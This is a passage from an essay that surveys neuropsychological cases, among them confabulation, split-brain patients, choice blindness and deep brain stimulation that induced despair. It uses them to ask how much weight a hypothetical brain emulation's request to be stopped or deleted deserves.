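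If the lawyer had demanded to leave hospital for court, her desperation would have been real, but her demand would have had little authority because there was no hearing. An emulation would be especially prone to this fault, since it would start with a lifetime of habits that had just stopped applying. The fault might not need a damaged region. Healthy volunteers who took L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, made more false alarms on a very hard version of the picture test than volunteers who took a drug that blocks dopamine. The effect was small and came from a laboratory task, but it may matter for emulations because present models leave out dopamine and other neuromodulators.

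### Whether patients say what they would like to be true

Schnider's theory explains why a patient mistakes an old memory for the present, but not why the patient recalls that particular memory. Aikaterini Fotopoulou, who also carried out the rubber-hand experiment, thinks the patient's wishes affect which memory is recalled. On her account, brain damage weakens the control of memory, and pleasant ideas then come to mind more easily than unpleasant ones.

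Her main evidence is the content of the confabulations. Outside raters who compared patients' claims with the truth tended to find the claims more pleasant. Her group also read patients short stories, some of them about the patient, and patients who confabulated tended to remember the unflattering stories about themselves as more flattering than they were. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* mentions other researchers who found a positive bias in patients' false memories.

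Patients might also confabulate because they gain something from it. *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions* points out that an invented answer spares them from saying "I don't know" and makes them feel competent. But an invented answer can have these benefits without being caused by them.

There is a simpler explanation for part of the bias. Patients in hospital with brain damage are usually worse off than they have ever been, so if they mistake an ordinary day from their past for today, they will seem to be imagining a better life, whatever they wish for. The story experiment is harder to explain this way, because the patients had only just heard the stories. But some patients confabulate grim things, which Fotopoulou's theory of wishful thinking does not predict. Schnider's group tested whether positive emotion interferes with the filter and found that it does not. Both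 accounts could still be partly right if a patient's wishes and mood influence which memories come to mind and the damaged filter then lets them all pass as current.

If the positive bias is real, a confabulating patient is more likely to hide misery than to invent it. If such a patient said cheerfully that she was busy at the clinic and had no complaints, that would be very weak evidence that she was content.

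*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes confabulators as certain that they are right and very resistant to correction. In its trial, however, patients confabulated less after training in which they learned short pieces of material, tried to recall them, and then heard which answers were right and which wrong. Patients on a waiting list did not improve until they had the same training. It may therefore be possible, after training, to ask such a patient again about a wish that rested on a false memory.

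### The chicken and the shovel

Confabulation about one's own reasons is easiest to study when the researcher knows the real reason and the speaker does not. An operation for severe epilepsy made this possible. To stop seizures from spreading, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half controls speech. A researcher can therefore flash a picture to the right hemisphere alone. The patient will say he saw nothing, but his left hand will pick out the matching object.

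In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested P.S., a teenage boy. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, and asked him to point to the pictures that went with them. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, and both choices were correct. When they asked him why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

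Gazzaniga's *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) reports that P.S. answered "quick as a flash". The part of his brain that was speaking had no information about the snow. P.S. combined what it did have, which was the claw, the chicken and the sight of his left hand pointing at a shovel, into a sensible reason that anyone who had not set up the test would have believed.

The split-brain patient P.S. was unusual because his right hemisphere could also read and spell. In *A divided mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) called him the first such patient who clearly had two conscious processes. Asked aloud what job he wanted, he said he would like to be a draughtsman. When the question went only to his right hemisphere, his left hand spelled out "automobile race" with letter tiles. Most split-brain patients' right hemispheres have too little language to give the second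 answer. If a fault cut off part of an emulation from its speech, a spoken request to be stopped might express the wishes of only the part that could still talk.

### V.P. and the frightening film

Gazzaniga has described in his books a similar test that involved a feeling. Researchers showed a film of someone pushing a man into a fire to only the right hemisphere of V.P., a woman who had had the same operation. When they asked her what she had seen, she did not really know, but she thought it was a white flash and maybe some red trees. She felt scared and jumpy and didn't know why. She said that perhaps she did not like the room, or perhaps Gazzaniga was making her nervous. She told one of his assistants that she liked him but was afraid of him just then.

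The operation spares the deep brain structures that both hemispheres share, which control a frightened person's racing heart and tense muscles. So the fear could reach the speaking hemisphere even though the film could not. LeDoux found something similar in the patient P.S., who could not say what a word was when it went only to his right hemisphere, but could say how good or bad it was.

One woman's remarks during one film are weak evidence for how often this happens. V.P. was also an imperfect case, because later scans showed that the surgeons had left some fibres of her corpus callosum in place. Those fibres may explain why she described something red, but they don't explain why she blamed the room. If they had carried enough of the film for her to know what had frightened her, she would presumably have mentioned the fire.

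### The interpreter and its critics

Gazzaniga and LeDoux attributed such answers to a mechanism in the left hemisphere, which they called the interpreter, that looks for the causes of whatever the person does and feels. If it has no information about the real cause, it supplies another. Gazzaniga thinks the interpreter runs all the time in everyone and that split-brain surgery only exposes it.

He supports this with a guessing game. A light appears at the top of a screen on 80% of trials and at the bottom on the rest, in random order. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. Most people look for a pattern instead, and end up guessing "top" on about 80% of trials and "bottom" on 20%. Since their guesses have nothing to do with where the light really appears, they are right on

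$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

or 68% of trials, which is the score Gazzaniga reports. Rats learn to choose the top nearly every time, and so does the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient. The left hemisphere goes on looking for the pattern and always has a theory about it. It also produces more false memories than the right.

Critics have raised three problems, some more serious than others. One is that the operation may not separate the hemispheres as completely as the story requires. *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of the patient DDC, cites growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in view, responding in words or with either hand. DDC seemed to combine shapes from both sides when he compared them deliberately, but not when the process was automatic. This is a serious objection to the claim that the operation creates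 two minds. It matters less for P.S.'s explanation of the shovel, because he would hardly have talked about a chicken shed if he had known about the snow.

The right hemisphere may also take an active part in reasoning. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* proposes that the left hemisphere reduces uncertainty by supplying explanations, and the right resolves inconsistencies between those explanations and the facts. On this view, P.S. confabulated partly because nothing was checking the explanation. The rubber-hand experiment counts against this proposal, as it does against Ramachandran's similar idea of an anomaly detector.

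The most damaging criticism of the interpreter theory is that confabulation may not need a special mechanism. When asked why they did something, people without brain damage also guess from what they can see. The interpreter would then be a name for ordinary reasoning with some of the evidence missing. If so, a fault anywhere in an emulation could make it confabulate, as long as the fault hides the cause of something the emulation feels or does.

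### Reasons that healthy people give

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. The shoppers explained their choices by the knit and the weave, and none mentioned the position.

In Sweden, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found a more direct method. In their first experiment, published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three trials he used a card trick to hand over the other one. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time and still had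 not noticed 70% by the end of the experiment.

Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the swapped photograph, such as liking a woman's earrings when the woman they had really chosen wore none. Others mentioned features of the original face that were missing from the one in their hand, so they sometimes gave a true reason. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that comparisons found no significant difference between explanations of real and swapped choices in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity.

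Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness, and it extends beyond faces. In 2012 they asked people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them on the form. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own opinion, and many argued for it. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* adds consumer choices and, more importantly here, reports of one's own symptoms, where people can end up explaining a rating they never gave.

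But *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a 2025 study, found signs in some participants' pupils and behaviour that they had registered swaps they did not report. They may have been too polite to accuse the experimenter, or may have noticed only dimly. Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, and weak preferences are easier to swap than strong ones. No one has shown that a person who wants to die can be tricked into giving reasons for staying alive.

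The experiments still show that, even in healthy people, fluent, specific and confident reasons are not a sign that the speaker knows the real cause. The same is true of language models, for partly different reasons. So an invented explanation would not show that an emulation was faulty. Its operators could also cause the error themselves. If they misreported one of its earlier answers and asked it to explain, it might give a convincing reason for an answer it never gave.

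### Sadness that outlasts the memory of its cause

Unlike V.P., who never consciously saw what had frightened her, some patients see the cause of a feeling and then forget it. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, tested five people who could form almost no new memories because of damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The patients watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips. These included the funeral in *Steel Magnolias*, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event in people with amnesia*.

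Five to ten minutes after the sad clips ended, the patients remembered little or nothing of them. A healthy person recalls about 30 details from a clip, and Medical Xpress (2010) reports that one patient could not recall any. But 20 to 30 minutes after the clips, the patients were still sadder than before. They also stayed happy after watching funny clips on another day. According to Memory Key's summary of the study, healthy people's sadness faded sooner than the patients' did. Perhaps remembering that the sadness came from a film helps it fade, although five patients are too few to be sure.

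Studies of larger groups have found similar results. In a later study by some of the same researchers, people with Alzheimer's disease watched similar films. Four of them could not remember any details, but all four were still sad after the memory test, and Discover reports that three were still sad 30 minutes later. In *Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions*, 20 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and 20 healthy people listened to stories that made them angry, afraid, sad or happy. Half an hour later, the patients had forgotten most of the stories, but they felt the emotions as strongly as the healthy group.

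Feinstein concluded that neglect by nursing home staff may leave a resident sad and lonely even though the resident can't remember why. Visitors who asked what was wrong might get no useful answer, or a complaint about the food.

An older case shows that such a person can be right to refuse something. In 1911 Édouard Claparède, a psychologist in Geneva, described a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome who did not recognise the doctors she saw every day. He once hid a pin between his fingers and pricked her as they shook hands. She soon forgot this, but when he reached for her hand again, she pulled it back. When he asked why, she said that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. Her reason would have sounded paranoid to anyone who did not know about the pin, but refusing his hand was sensible.

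### Right about the feeling, wrong about the cause

V.P. was right that she was scared but wrong that the room or Gazzaniga had scared her. A listener who believed both claims would have changed the room. A listener who saw that the room was harmless and concluded that nothing was the matter would have made a worse mistake, because V.P. would still have been frightened and no one would have been looking for the reason.

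Suppose she had asked to move next door. Agreeing would have been kind, but if the film had kept playing there, she would still have been afraid. If the film had happened to end as she moved, her fear would have faded over the next half hour and everyone would have blamed the old room. Changing the supposed cause once and seeing whether the person feels better is therefore a poor test, because feelings outlast their causes and also fade without help.

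An emulation could be in V.P.'s position for much longer. A wrong constant in the circuits that produce fear might keep it frightened all day, and it would have no way of perceiving the error. It would look for a cause and blame its operators, its simulated room or the fact that it is a copy. It might ask for a different operator or a window. If the operators granted each request, it would still be afraid and would soon blame something else. They might then decide that it was impossible to please, even though its complaints were their best evidence of the fault.

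A request to be stopped is different from a request for a window, because stopping would end the fear whatever had caused it. An emulation that asked to be stopped because it could not bear to be a copy would be mistaken in thinking that nothing else could end its fear. It would see a choice between being stopped and being frightened indefinitely, when its operators might be able to fix the problem by correcting one number. The request therefore has much less authority for as long as a repair is possible. If the operators had searched for months and could not find the fault, the choice the emulation thought it faced would be close to its real one, and its mistake about the cause would matter much less.

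The operators could look for the cause more carefully than doctors can. They could correct the suspected constant in one copy of the emulation, change the operator or the room for another, and leave a third as it was. If only the first copy calmed down, the constant would be the cause. The comparison should be short, because two frightened copies would have to keep running until it ended. The emulation's own explanation might still be right. The experiments show that people's explanations can be false, not that they usually are, and some people might really hate being a copy.

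Removing an emulation's fear might not remove its wish to be stopped. People who accept a swapped choice as their own sometimes come to prefer it, and Schnider's patients could remember as real events things they had only talked about. An emulation that had said for weeks that it hated being a copy, at first only to explain its fear, might still believe this after the repair and argue for it calmly and well. The operators could restart it from a state saved before the fault and see whether it came to the same view. If it did not, they would have two sincere answers from the same person, and the repaired emulation could object that it had thought about the question for longer.

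## A wish to die caused by an electrode

Doctors in Paris tested whether an electrode was causing a patient's misery by switching its current off and on again. She wanted to die while the current ran through one point in her brain, and the wish went away when they switched it off. Operators might test the cause of an emulation's misery in much the same way.

She was having deep brain stimulation, which doctors use mainly for Parkinson's disease. In that disease the neurons that make dopamine die, and the patient becomes stiff, slow and shaky. Surgeons place a thin electrode in each side of the brain and connect it by a cable under the skin to a pulse generator below the collarbone. The usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The substantia nigra, which contains the dopamine neurons, is just below it.

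### The lowest contact on the left

*Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani, Damier and colleagues, 1999) describes a 65-year-old woman who had had Parkinson's disease for 30 years. She had no history of psychiatric illness, including depression. Levodopa, the standard drug, had not affected her mood, but by then it was causing disabling involuntary movements, so surgeons implanted electrodes on both sides of her brain. Each electrode had four contacts, numbered 0 to 3 from the bottom, spread over 7.5 mm. Ten days after the operation, the doctors tested the contacts one at a time, slowly raising the voltage until her symptoms improved or a side effect appeared.

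The doctors delivered 2.4 volts through contact 0 on the left for seven minutes, in pulses of 60 microseconds at 130 pulses a second. Within five seconds the patient's face showed profound sadness. She leaned to the right, began to cry and said, "I no longer wish to live, to see anything, hear anything, feel anything." When the doctors asked whether she was in pain, she said no, she was fed up with life, everything was useless and she was scared. She wanted to hide in a corner, and she asked why she was bothering them. She was alert throughout and had no hallucinations, and her movement and thinking did not change.

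The depression disappeared less than 90 seconds after the current stopped. For the next five minutes she was slightly elated, joked with the examiner and pulled his tie. She remembered the whole episode.

Brain scans showed that contact 0 was in the middle of the substantia nigra. The contacts that helped her began 2 mm higher, in the subthalamic nucleus, and did not change her mood. With continuous stimulation through these and one contact on the right, she could stop taking her Parkinson's drugs within a month.

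### Ruling out other explanations

The woman might have been crying because she had been ill for 30 years and had just had brain surgery. To check that the current was responsible, the doctors repeated the stimulation with her written consent on two successive days, about three weeks after the operation. They first turned both electrodes off for an hour, then either stimulated contact 0 or only pretended to, without telling her which. The real current made her extremely depressed again within seconds, while pretending to start or stop it had no effect.

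The repetitions also showed that her despair was not a reaction to being stiff and slow. On the first day she had gone 12 hours without levodopa, and turning off the electrodes raised her score on a 108-point scale of motor symptoms from 10 to 35, but her mood did not change until the doctors switched on contact 0. On the second day she had taken levodopa and her score was only 15, but contact 0 depressed her just the same. She cried more and was agitated, whereas the day before she had barely moved. Schildkrout points out in *Depression With an Uncommon Cause* that she was not reacting to having electrodes in her head either, since the same stimulation 2 mm higher caused no distress.

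Eight months after surgery, Bejjani's team measured blood flow in her brain with PET while contact 0 was on and again after it had been off for eight minutes. She was sad during the stimulation, though less so than before, and felt as if her body were being sucked into a black hole. Blood flow rose in the left orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala, the left globus pallidus and thalamus, and the right parietal lobe. The team suspected that the current had disturbed neurons running from the substantia nigra to the thalamus, which connects to the frontal lobes. They thought a lack of dopamine was an unlikely cause, because she had not been depressed when her Parkinson's symptoms were at their worst. The scans cannot show which of these regions produced the sadness and which were responding to it.

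None of the other 19 patients the team had treated this way became depressed when the doctors tested their contacts. Her anatomy or the exact position of the electrode may explain the difference. Only one patient reacted this way, but the doctors produced the reaction on four separate occasions, and at least the last three were blinded.

### What to call her state

Bejjani and colleagues considered the episode a major depression because it met all but two of the nine criteria in the American diagnostic manual. Those two, changes in weight and sleep, cannot appear within minutes. The episode did not strictly qualify, because the manual requires symptoms to last two weeks.

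Simmons and Dashtipour (2015), in *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, doubt that the state was ordinary depression. They compared the published cases and found features unusual in depression, such as fear and a sense of moving into darkness. One patient with a history of depression called the state "similar in some respects to my depression but a thousand times worse". A psychiatrist who examined another patient during stimulation judged that her symptoms, though profound, did not amount to a major depressive episode. If this is a separate condition, treatments for depression might not work on it, but nothing in these descriptions suggests it is milder.

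### Other patients whose mood changed with the current

The journal printed three letters in reply to the Paris report, from Bezerra, Martinez and colleagues (1999), from Kumar, Krack and Pollak (1999), and from William Landau and Joel Perlmutter. Catalogues index the letter by Kumar's group under laughter, and in 2001 Kumar and Krack were among the researchers who reported that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus could cause uncontrollable, mirthful laughter. Piasecki and Jefferson (2004), in *Psychiatric Complications of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, cite a Spanish group in which three of the first 15 patients became manic within 48 hours of stimulation through the lowest contacts. After their doctors switched to higher contacts, the three recovered over two weeks.

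Simmons and Dashtipour's own patient was a 54-year-old man who began to cry two or three minutes after the doctors turned on a contact that greatly improved his movement. He could not say why he was upset, either then or afterwards, though he remembered everything. Ten months later he agreed to let them induce the state again and measure it with a questionnaire, on which 39 is the most depressed score. He scored 15 before, 19 during and 6 after. The small rise is surprising in a man who was visibly distraught, and the researchers suggest that he could not express how bad he felt because he could hardly concentrate on the questions. The scores are hard to interpret, however, because he knew when the current was on and had by then developed a separate, milder depression.

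*Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* (Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues, 2009) describes the most instructive of the later cases. A 58-year-old man felt sudden terror when surgeons tested stimulation 3 mm below their target. His pulse rose above 150 and he sweated heavily. The terror vanished within seconds when they stopped and returned when they repeated the test without warning him. They placed the electrode higher, and his movement improved greatly. But after the operation he complained constantly of sadness, anxiety and loss of interest, and met the criteria for major depression. Antidepressants did not help. After three months his doctors turned the stimulator off. His tremor and slowness returned within seconds, but his mood improved quickly. With his consent they turned it on again, and the depression came back. They then moved the stimulation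 up by 2 mm on each side, which preserved the improvement in his movement. His score on a standard depression questionnaire fell from 14 to 3, its level before surgery.

Reducing stimulation may also be dangerous. Mahgoub and Kotbi, in *Acute Depression and Suicidal Attempt Following Lowering the Frequency*, describe a 66-year-old man who had had electrodes for eight years. Within 24 hours of his neurologist lowering the frequency from 185 to 60 pulses a second, he became depressed and took a serious overdose of sleeping pills. His suicidal thoughts disappeared over the few days after the neurologist raised the frequency again. A published reply, *DBS, Parkinson's Disease, and Suicide*, suggested that their conclusions might need qualifying, but accepted that stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus is associated with many psychiatric side effects, including depression. The man had been depressed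 once before, after he retired. It would have been unethical to lower the frequency again to see what would happen, and nobody did, so this case is much weaker evidence than the one from Paris.

Larger studies have not settled whether stimulation makes suicide more common. *The effect of deep brain stimulation on the non-motor symptoms* cites a series of 5,311 patients, of whom 0.9% attempted suicide after surgery and 0.45% killed themselves. A randomised trial of 255 patients with stimulation and 299 without found no increase, but it was probably too small to detect one. Researchers also disagree about the rate to expect without surgery. *Suicidality Associated With Deep Brain Stimulation in Extrapyramidal Diseases* states that people with Parkinson's disease are much less likely than others to kill themselves, whereas *Parkinson's Disease-Related Risk of Suicide and Effect of Deep Brain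 Stimulation* found a higher risk after leaving out one older study. Patients also reduce their dopamine drugs after surgery, and some are disappointed by the result. Either could lower a patient's mood even if the current had no direct effect on it.

### The argument from an artificial cause

The Paris case seems to support the argument that other people can disregard a wish produced by a device, because such a wish is not the person's own. The woman would not have wanted to die without the current.

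But her misery was real whatever had caused it, and the doctors could not reasonably have ignored it. They turned off the current, which relieved her without granting her wish to die and without anyone having to decide whether the wish was truly hers. They had let the current run for seven minutes while they questioned her. The delay was defensible the first time, when nobody knew what was happening, but leaving someone in that state out of curiosity would be hard to justify.

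It is more plausible that they could disregard what she said as a decision about her life. Helping her die would have been absurd. But the argument is wrong about why, because every wish has physical causes. Schildkrout notes that all human behaviour has a basis in the brain. In *Comprehensive coverage*, a review of a book that discusses the case, Bate asks who can say which causes of happiness and sadness are artificial, given that people get both from books, films, cocaine and pilgrimages. If a physical cause were enough to discredit a wish, the wish to live would be discredited too.

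Coming from a device or drug is not enough to make a wish or mood inauthentic. The woman's good mood in the following months also depended on a device, or at least coexisted with one that ran all day. The man who took the overdose wanted to live when stimulated at 185 pulses a second and to die at 60, and both settings were artificial. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders* reports that some patients who had electrodes for depression relapsed when the battery ran down and improved when doctors replaced it. It would be perverse to tell them that only the relapse was authentic. A small stroke near the same spot might have produced the same despair as the electrode, and its natural cause would not give the wish to die any more authority.

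### What else was wrong with the wish

The sudden onset of the woman's wish to die matters less than it seems to, although it is the most striking difference from an ordinary wish to die. People can want to die within seconds of hearing that their child has been killed, and the wish makes sense. The woman's case was odd because nothing in her life had changed in those five seconds. A current can also cause a depression that lasts for months, as it did in Sabolek's patient, and a wish to die that grew out of such a depression might come on gradually. A sudden change mainly helps doctors know when to look for a cause.

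The neurologist Antonio Damasio discusses the case in *Looking for Spinoza* and argues that the current first produced the outward signs of sadness, then the feeling, and only then her thoughts that life was useless. He thinks the brain links emotions and thoughts in both directions, so someone who becomes sad for no reason will soon think of things that normally cause sadness. Like V.P., who felt scared and blamed the room, the woman had a feeling without its usual cause, and she blamed her whole life. The published report gives times for her expressions but not for her thoughts, so the exact order comes only from Damasio, who heard of the case from colleagues. But she had clearly not been thinking about death beforehand.

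Nothing in the record supports the idea that 30 years of illness had given her good reasons to despair and the current merely brought out what she had kept to herself, though this is possible. If it were true, her mood should have depended on how ill she was. But her mood did not change when her symptoms got much worse with the electrodes off, and contact 0 made her despair whether she could move well or badly.

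Her later view also suggests this. According to Damasio, she asked afterwards what it had been about, because she had felt awful and did not know why. She was slightly elated in those first five minutes, so her puzzlement then was not a settled judgement. Better evidence is that she agreed, once her mood was normal, to have the same contact switched on again. If she had believed that the current had shown her the truth about her life, she would probably not have agreed to have her reaction studied as a side effect. Still, patients sometimes agree to things to please doctors who have helped them, and nobody published a fuller account of what she thought.

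There is reason to prefer her later view, even though she might have dismissed her usual contentment as an illusion while the current was on. Afterwards she could remember both states, unlike Ramachandran's patient BM, who seemed to remember only one at a time, and she knew what had caused the change. During the first episode she did not know that her despair depended on a switch and would be gone within 90 seconds of someone turning it off. She therefore failed to appreciate her situation, because she was weighing death against endless despair when she actually faced the same future she had been content with ten minutes earlier.

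### When the cause cannot simply be switched off

If this is what undermined her wish, the same wish could deserve much more weight in someone whose state could not be relieved. Simmons and Dashtipour mention patients of Kumar's group who became depressed when stimulated through the electrode contact that helped their movement most. If no other setting helped, one of them might ask to have the stimulator turned off, knowing that the stiffness would return. Doctors should take that request seriously, even though a device had caused the misery behind it, because the patient would face a real choice between depression and stiffness. A wish to die would need much more scrutiny, but if every setting and treatment had failed, the artificial cause would be no reason to ignore it.

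Some requests also depend on the person being right about more things. If the Paris patient had begged the doctors to turn off the current, her plea would have deserved great weight, even though the current had caused it, because she needed to know only that she was suffering and wanted it to end. To justify her wish to die, she also had to be right about the rest of her life. Operators could likewise be right to pause an emulation as soon as it asked, but to try a repair before acting on a request for permanent deletion.

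An emulation would probably resemble Sabolek's patient more than the woman in Paris. His doctors left the setting alone for three months because he was moving so well, and treated his depression with drugs. He passed extensive tests of memory, attention and reasoning. If he had asked to die in the second month, he would have looked like anyone else whose severe depression drugs had not relieved. Operators who were pleased with an emulation's memory and conversation might also be slow to suspect its settings. If the fault had been there since the emulation first ran, they could compare its mood only with what they knew of the person whose brain they had copied.

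If operators changed the suspected constant and the wish to die went away, that would not prove that a fault had caused the wish. Stimulation can also make people manic or make them laugh, so some setting might cheer up almost anyone, including a person with excellent reasons for grief. Sabolek's doctors knew what their patient had been like before surgery, and his mood returned to that level. To judge whether the new value was correct or had only stopped the emulation from complaining, operators would need similar evidence, such as measurements from the original brain or knowledge of the original person's usual mood.

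## Crying without sadness, pain that does not distress, and automatic speech

The woman in Paris cried because she was in despair, although an electrode had caused it. But some people with brain damage cry when they are not sad. Others say a needle hurts but smile as it goes in, or call for help during an epileptic seizure and may mean nothing by it. If an emulation could do the same, its sobbing or pleading would be weaker evidence of distress than it seems. But observers mostly learn that the feeling is missing by asking the patient, whose answer comes from the same damaged brain.

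### A man who cried at jokes

C.B., a 51-year-old landscaper, had a stroke in March 1998 and immediately began to cry, and soon also to laugh, for no good reason. *Pathological laughter and crying* (Parvizi, Anderson and colleagues, 2001) reports that he still had several attacks a day when the researchers first examined him about 14 months later. He cried at a joke and laughed when he failed a frustrating test. Sometimes his laughter turned into crying although nothing around him had changed. One laugh made another more likely, so he could burst out laughing at neutral things for half an hour or more. He could do little to prevent an attack but usually gained some control within two minutes.

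Several observations suggest that unhappiness did not cause his crying. His answers to standard questionnaires showed no significant depression or anxiety. Apart from the outbursts, his behaviour was entirely appropriate. He knew the outbursts were abnormal, and they embarrassed him deeply. His score on a 54-point scale of their severity fell from 20 to 2 after two weeks on the antidepressant citalopram, and to 0 after six. The drug's success does not show that he had been depressed, since Parvizi and colleagues think it may have raised the threshold for triggering an attack.

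However, C.B. also said that after a long episode he would eventually feel jolly or sad, depending on whether he had been laughing or crying. Embarrassment might explain the sadness but not the jolliness. The laughing or crying seems to have produced the feeling. Antonio Damasio, who also worked on C.B.'s case, later proposed the same order for the woman in Paris. If the feeling came second, C.B. could have truthfully denied feeling sad seconds into a crying attack and truthfully said he was sad half an hour later.

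### What goes wrong in the brain

The traditional explanation dates from 1924, when the neurologist S. A. K. Wilson proposed that a centre in the upper brainstem coordinates the face and breathing during laughter and crying. On this account, the motor areas of the cortex normally inhibit the centre, and a stroke that cuts the connection removes that inhibition.

Parvizi and colleagues point out that a loss of voluntary control does not explain why one trigger can produce first laughter and then tears, or why a joke would make a patient cry. Many of these patients can also still control their face and breathing at will, and can imitate laughing and crying when asked, which is odd if they have lost that control.

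C.B.'s scans suggested another explanation. He had five small areas of damage, all in the white matter of the brainstem and cerebellum, along the route that carries information from the cortex to the cerebellum. The researchers think the cerebellum learns how strongly to laugh or cry in each kind of situation and adjusts the response automatically. It might also set the threshold for responding at all. In their view, C.B.'s cerebellum received only part of the information about his situation, so it adjusted his responses badly. In an earlier study by the same group, part of the route from the cortex to the cerebellum became more active when 14 people relived a sad event in a scanner.

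One patient's case is not enough to choose between the two explanations. Older autopsies of 30 patients found damage in all of them to the internal capsule, which carries both the fibres to the cerebellum and the motor fibres Wilson had in mind, so the damage fits either explanation. In both, the fault lies mainly in the control of emotional expression, so a patient could cry without being sad. But Parvizi and colleagues allow that the cerebellum may also influence the regions that set off emotions, in which case a similar fault could cause sadness as well as tears.

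### Patients who feel what they show

Many doctors treat the absence of a matching feeling as part of the diagnosis. *Pathological laughter as prodromal manifestation of transient ischemic attacks* lists the neurologist Klaus Poeck's criteria, which include that the outburst comes with no corresponding change in feeling and no lasting change in mood. *Pseudobulbar Affect*, a 2025 review that uses another name for the condition, still calls it a disorder of emotional expression, not experience. Under such strict criteria, a patient who sobs uncontrollably and feels wretched does not have the condition. The statement that these patients are not sad is therefore true by definition, and it tells us little about whether another person who cannot stop crying is sad.

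In *Behaviour, physiology and experience of pathological laughing and crying*, Olney, Goodkind and colleagues (2011) instead waited for outbursts in the laboratory. They studied 21 people who had the outbursts because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement, and 14 people with ALS who did not have them. Nineteen of the 21 had at least one episode that they agreed was pathological, for a total of 56 episodes. Many followed a suitable trigger, and the patients often reported strong feelings that matched the display. Their faces and bodies also reacted more during the episodes than during sad or amusing films.

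The matching feelings have more than one possible explanation. Hard sobbing raises the heart rate by itself, so the bodily measurements do not confirm sadness. The sad and funny films shown in the laboratory are also more suitable triggers for crying and laughter than everyday events are. And someone who has just sobbed may infer that he must have been sad, much as the split-brain patient P.S. worked out a reason for the shovel. But a patient who reports no sadness may also be inferring this, from having had nothing to be sad about. *Definitions, phenomenology, diagnosis, and management of the disorders of laughter and crying*, a 2023 consensus statement by Brazilian specialists, takes the laboratory evidence at face value and concludes that in ALS the episodes most often go with felt distress.

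Pathological laughter probably occurs both with and without the matching emotion. *A Neuroanatomy of Positive Affect Display* (2022) describes two people with the condition. One had brain electrodes and laughed without pleasure, but only when both sides of the brain were being stimulated. The other did feel amused, to an exaggerated degree.

Patients who cry without sadness may still be unhappy about crying. *Pseudobulbar Affect* mentions embarrassment, withdrawal from other people and misdiagnosis as depression. A listener who asked C.B. only whether he was sad would have missed his distress.

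### Patients who do not mind pain

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient with what they called pain asymbolia, who said that a painful stimulus hurt, smiled, and held out her hand to the examiner for more. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, studied six patients with damage on one side of the brain, four on the left and two on the right. The damage included the insula in all six, and the researchers suggested that it had cut the connections between sensory areas and the emotional areas of the limbic system.

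*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) describes how Berthier's team chose and tested patients with pain asymbolia. The team accepted only people who were alert and cooperative, had no dementia, confusion or psychiatric history, and could perceive pain. The examiners then applied heat, heavy pressure and pinpricks, squeezed the patients' calves and Achilles tendons, and threatened them with slaps, punches and needles to the eye. The patients barely flinched and did not complain. Some laughed, and none became angry with the examiners.

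Behaviour alone could not have shown whether the six patients felt pain, because a person who feels no pain and a person who feels it without being moved by it often behave identically, as Klein and Duval (2023) point out in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* The same doubt applies to Mademoiselle X, who did not react when Cotard pushed pins into her skin. To find out whether their patients felt pain, Berthier's team gave three of the six electric shocks of increasing strength and asked them to say when the shock first became painful and when it became intolerable. The patients called it painful at 5.1 milliamperes on average, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, a difference the researchers did not count as significant. The range between "painful" and "intolerable" was more than 600% wider in the patients.

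This is the best evidence that the patients registered the pain and did not mind it, but with only three patients and five controls, a real difference in the first number could easily go unnoticed. A patient might also remember how strong a shock has to be before people call it painful, and use the word correctly without being in pain.

### Three readings of asymbolia

In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, the philosopher Nikola Grahek argued that pain has separable parts. One signals damage to the body, and another makes the pain unpleasant and moves the person to act. He thought patients with pain asymbolia have only the first part, so they feel real pain but do not find it unpleasant.

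Colin Klein thinks asymbolia changes the patient rather than the pain. He argues that people with the condition have stopped caring about their bodies in the way that normally gives pain its force. His view explains why they also ignore threatening gestures, loud noises and, reportedly, oncoming trucks. Grahek's account, which places the fault in the pain, does not explain this. A critic can reply that strokes often damage neighbouring regions with unrelated functions, so the two symptoms may have separate causes.

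Klein also compares the condition to depersonalisation, in which people may feel that a pain is not theirs. Klein and Duval quote a patient of the French psychologist Pierre Janet who described "a pain that did not reach the soul" and did not know whether they were suffering. Another patient, in a 1907 report, said that being pricked felt as if it were being done to someone else, although she could still feel touch.

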